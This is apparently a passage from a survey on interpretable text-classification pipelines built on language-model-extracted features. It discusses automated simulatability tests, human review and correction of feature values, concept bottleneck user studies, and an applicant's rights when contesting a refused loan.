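Such experiments are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the people with language models. The language model first receives a description of the task, sometimes with a general explanation of the classifier. It then sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, sometimes with an explanation of each prediction. Finally, it predicts the classifier's output for new texts, without explanations of those outputs because the explanations could reveal the answer. Running 24,560 versions of the experiment with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

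The explanations in these tests were concepts that software had found inside the classifiers, not answers to prompted questions. The methods for finding concepts ranked in much the same order with all three stand-ins for people. The explanations made no clear difference when the stand-in could see class names such as "surgeon", and helped only when the team replaced those names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the methods would rank the same way with people.

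A follow-up study, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, suggests why the explanations mattered so little. The team gave stand-ins only the task description and the class names, with no explanations and no examples of the classifier's behavior. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, a stand-in that always gave the true label would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must also match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

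0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

The stand-ins were evidently classifying the texts themselves and often making the same mistakes as a classifier they knew nothing about. Telling them to imitate the classifier generally lowered their scores.

Hiding the class names prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that only matched each anonymous label to its class name, for example Class_0 to "surgeon". It beat every genuine method, although it contains nothing about how the classifier works. A pipeline feature that restates the label could win such a test in the same way. The team recommends always including this empty explanation as a baseline and choosing tasks that the stand-in model can't solve from general knowledge. The stand-ins they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and did not write out their reasoning. Stronger models may use explanations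 better, but they can also solve more tasks without them.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning helps predict that model in particular. GPT-5-mini predicted how small models would answer a question about a passage. Reading Llama 3 8B's reasoning about an earlier question on the same passage improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points. But the same reasoning improved its predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, so most of the benefit came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. A team testing a pipeline could likewise check whether the pipeline's features help people predict an unrelated system just as well.

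### Checking a value

Quotations from an email make it easier to catch a wrong "yes" for the feature "mentions a deadline" than a missed deadline. To check a "yes", a reviewer has to read the feature's definition, find the relevant passage and decide whether it qualifies. A quotation makes the passage much quicker to find, though the reviewer still needs some context. "Our lawyer gave us until Friday" contains a deadline, but the company may not be the one that has to meet it. For a "no", there is usually nothing to quote, so the reviewer has to read the whole email.

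Reviewers rarely have time to check every value, so *Measuring What Matters* limits how many a person can check per case. A weighted sum helps reviewers choose which ones to check. The complaint email from the start had a score of 0.1 and a probability of 0.52. Suppose the company acts on anything above 0.5. If the "yes" for the deadline is wrong, the probability falls to 0.25, and if the "yes" for earlier contact is wrong, it falls to 0.43. If the extractor missed a citation of a law, the probability rises to 0.73 and the company still acts. A reviewer who only wants to know whether the decision is right can therefore skip the question about the law, provided the other two answers are correct.

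*HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts in a question that supported a language model's answer, which is similar to quoting evidence for a feature value. People had up to two minutes to judge whether each answer was right. With highlights, they took about 47 seconds per answer, nearly 25% less time than without them. They were better at recognizing right answers but also more likely to accept wrong ones. A quotation next to a feature value could likewise lead reviewers to accept a wrong value if they take the quotation's presence as proof.

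*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a text pipeline. In it, 363 people decided whether emails were fraudulent, and 342 others told two species of sparrow apart. A logistic regression also predicted the answer from six yes/no features. The email features included "time pressure" and "reply request". Small classifiers trained on the dataset's annotations supplied their values, rather than a language model answering questions about each email. Some participants could change the feature values and see the prediction update.

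These participants changed only 22% of the wrong values for emails and 33% of those for birds, and about a third of them never changed anything. Some may have noticed a mistake and relied on their own judgment, since their task was to classify the item, not to correct the features. The low rates therefore don't prove that participants accepted the other values without reading them.

Doctors may be no more inclined to intervene. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a model that was right on 70% of the images. When the doctors changed no feature values, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time. Furby and colleagues see this as a sign that the doctors trusted the model too much. But the doctors may have left the values alone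 where the model was obviously right, which would also explain the high agreement.

Showing the weights can make mistakes harder to spot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which their model priced far too high because each bathroom added $350,000. In three of the four experiments, people who saw the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who didn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference did not appear in the experiment where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, or when a message pointed out the unusual layout.

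Both remedies would be easy to try in a text pipeline. Reviewers could answer a feature question before seeing the extractor's answer. The nurses in the German care-home study did not do this. Software could also flag emails that look different from the training texts.

### Correcting a value

The best-known evidence that corrections improve predictions is the knee x-ray experiment by Koh and colleagues, in which a program made the corrections. The benefit depended on how the team had trained the second model. A second model trained on true findings made the best predictions once the program had corrected all ten findings, but did slightly worse than the others before any correction.

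The earlier example, in which half of the extractor's "yes" answers about deadlines are wrong, shows why. Of the emails it marks "yes", 30% lead to the regulator, compared with 40% of the emails that really set a deadline.

| Deadline answer | Actual rate | Prediction if trained on extracted answers | Prediction if trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", not yet checked | 30% | 30% | 40% |
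| "Yes", confirmed by a reviewer | 40% | 30% | 40% |

Most text pipelines train the prediction model on answers extracted by the language model. When a reviewer confirms that an email mentions a deadline, the prediction doesn't change, even though the answer is now more certain. Training on human answers solves this but makes the predictions for unchecked emails too high. A team could instead give confirmed answers their own weight, but would need enough reviewed emails to estimate it.

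When features are scores rather than yes-or-no values, a person correcting one must also decide what number to enter. For bird photographs, Koh and colleagues replaced a wrong score with one near the top or bottom of the range seen in training. They also found that corrections on the x-rays helped less when the second model was linear than when it was a small neural network, and could not explain why. Corrections may therefore help less in text pipelines, where the second model is usually linear.

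Giving a model true information can fix wrong predictions but also spoil right ones. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, software raised the scores of attributes labeled as present in bird photographs, which fixed 60.7% of the wrong predictions but changed 9.9% of the right ones. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), which classifies images from written captions, reports gains of 12 to 14 percentage points from "human intervention", but software made the changes. It added to each caption the top concept for the image's true class, which a person could do only by already knowing the answer.

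Results with real people are more modest. The table shows how often participants in Bogani and colleagues' study classified an item correctly. The researchers chose the items so that the model classified 80% of them correctly.

| What people saw | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's prediction | 81% | 79% |
| The prediction and the features | 83% | 82% |
| The prediction and features they could change | 83% | 83% |

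The three kinds of help did not differ significantly from one another in either task. On emails, however, the features seemed to help people avoid the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, people who saw fixed features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction.

Changing the features helped with birds but not with emails. People classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed a value and 79% when they hadn't, compared with 82% and 83% for emails. Bogani and colleagues suggest that features work better when they are easy to identify, like a striped chest, unlike an "operational tone". People also changed 9% of the email values that matched the annotations, compared with 5% for birds. If at most about 29% of the displayed email values were wrong, most of the changes to emails replaced values that matched the annotations.

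Leaving out people who never made changes raised accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly higher than in the group that saw only the prediction. The people who made changes may also have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion made no difference for emails, so motivation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In the dermatology study, the doctors' changes mostly made the feature values more accurate, but only 14 of their 93 changes altered the model's prediction. In a larger experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model, and correcting the model's feature values did not significantly improve their play. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models often gave little weight to the features people chose to correct. They also cite an earlier recommender of text documents in which editing feature values improved the recommendations by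 20% to 47%. Users of a recommender presumably know what they want to read, so their corrections are unusually reliable.

No study seems to have compared people who can correct a pipeline's prompted text features with people who can't. A radiologist used CHiLL's features to uncover a wrong edema label, which is encouraging but involved only one report.

### Contesting a refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a pipeline to read the letter submitted with each loan application, and refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 25%. One applicant writes that she took three months of unpaid leave last year and has since returned to full pay. The extractor answers "yes" to "has reduced income", which has a weight of 1.0. Her total score is −0.4, which gives a 40% chance of default. With a "no", her score would be −1.4 and the chance 20%, and she would get the loan.

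| Her objection | What it challenges | Who is affected if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| "My income isn't reduced any more" | The value | Only her |
| "Leave that has ended shouldn't count" | The definition | Everyone whose answer would change, and others through retraining |
| "Reduced income shouldn't matter this much" | The weight | Every applicant with that feature |
| "You ignored my savings" | The list of features | Potentially everyone |

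If the definition refers to current income, the letter settles her first objection and the lender can recalculate the score immediately. If it covers any reduction in the past year, the extractor was right and her objection is to the definition. To change the definition, the lender would have to run the extractor on its old letters again and retrain the second model, because the weight of 1.0 was learned using the old definition. One applicant's case can't show that a weight is wrong, since a weight describes a pattern across many borrowers. But if reviewers keep overturning the same feature for the same reason, its definition probably needs rewriting.

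US law gives her a right to reasons, which is narrower than a right to a correction. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the lender to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. It can't just tell her that her score was too low or that it followed internal policy. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. A notice could therefore cite "reduced income" without giving the feature's definition, its weight or the sentence from her letter. She would need at least the definition to know whether the value was wrong. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people dispute errors in a credit bureau's file, but an answer that the lender's own software extracted from her letter would not normally be in that file.

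A weighted sum makes it fairly easy to pick the principal reasons for a refusal. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and the pipeline already calculates those points. It is harder to guarantee that the reasons are accurate. If the extractor misread the applicant's letter, "reduced income" correctly names the feature that lowered her chances but is false about her. If a soft value also reflects how fluently she writes, the feature's name doesn't fully describe what the lender considered. Butler and colleagues did not test whether a refused applicant could use their credit model's explanation to find a mistake.
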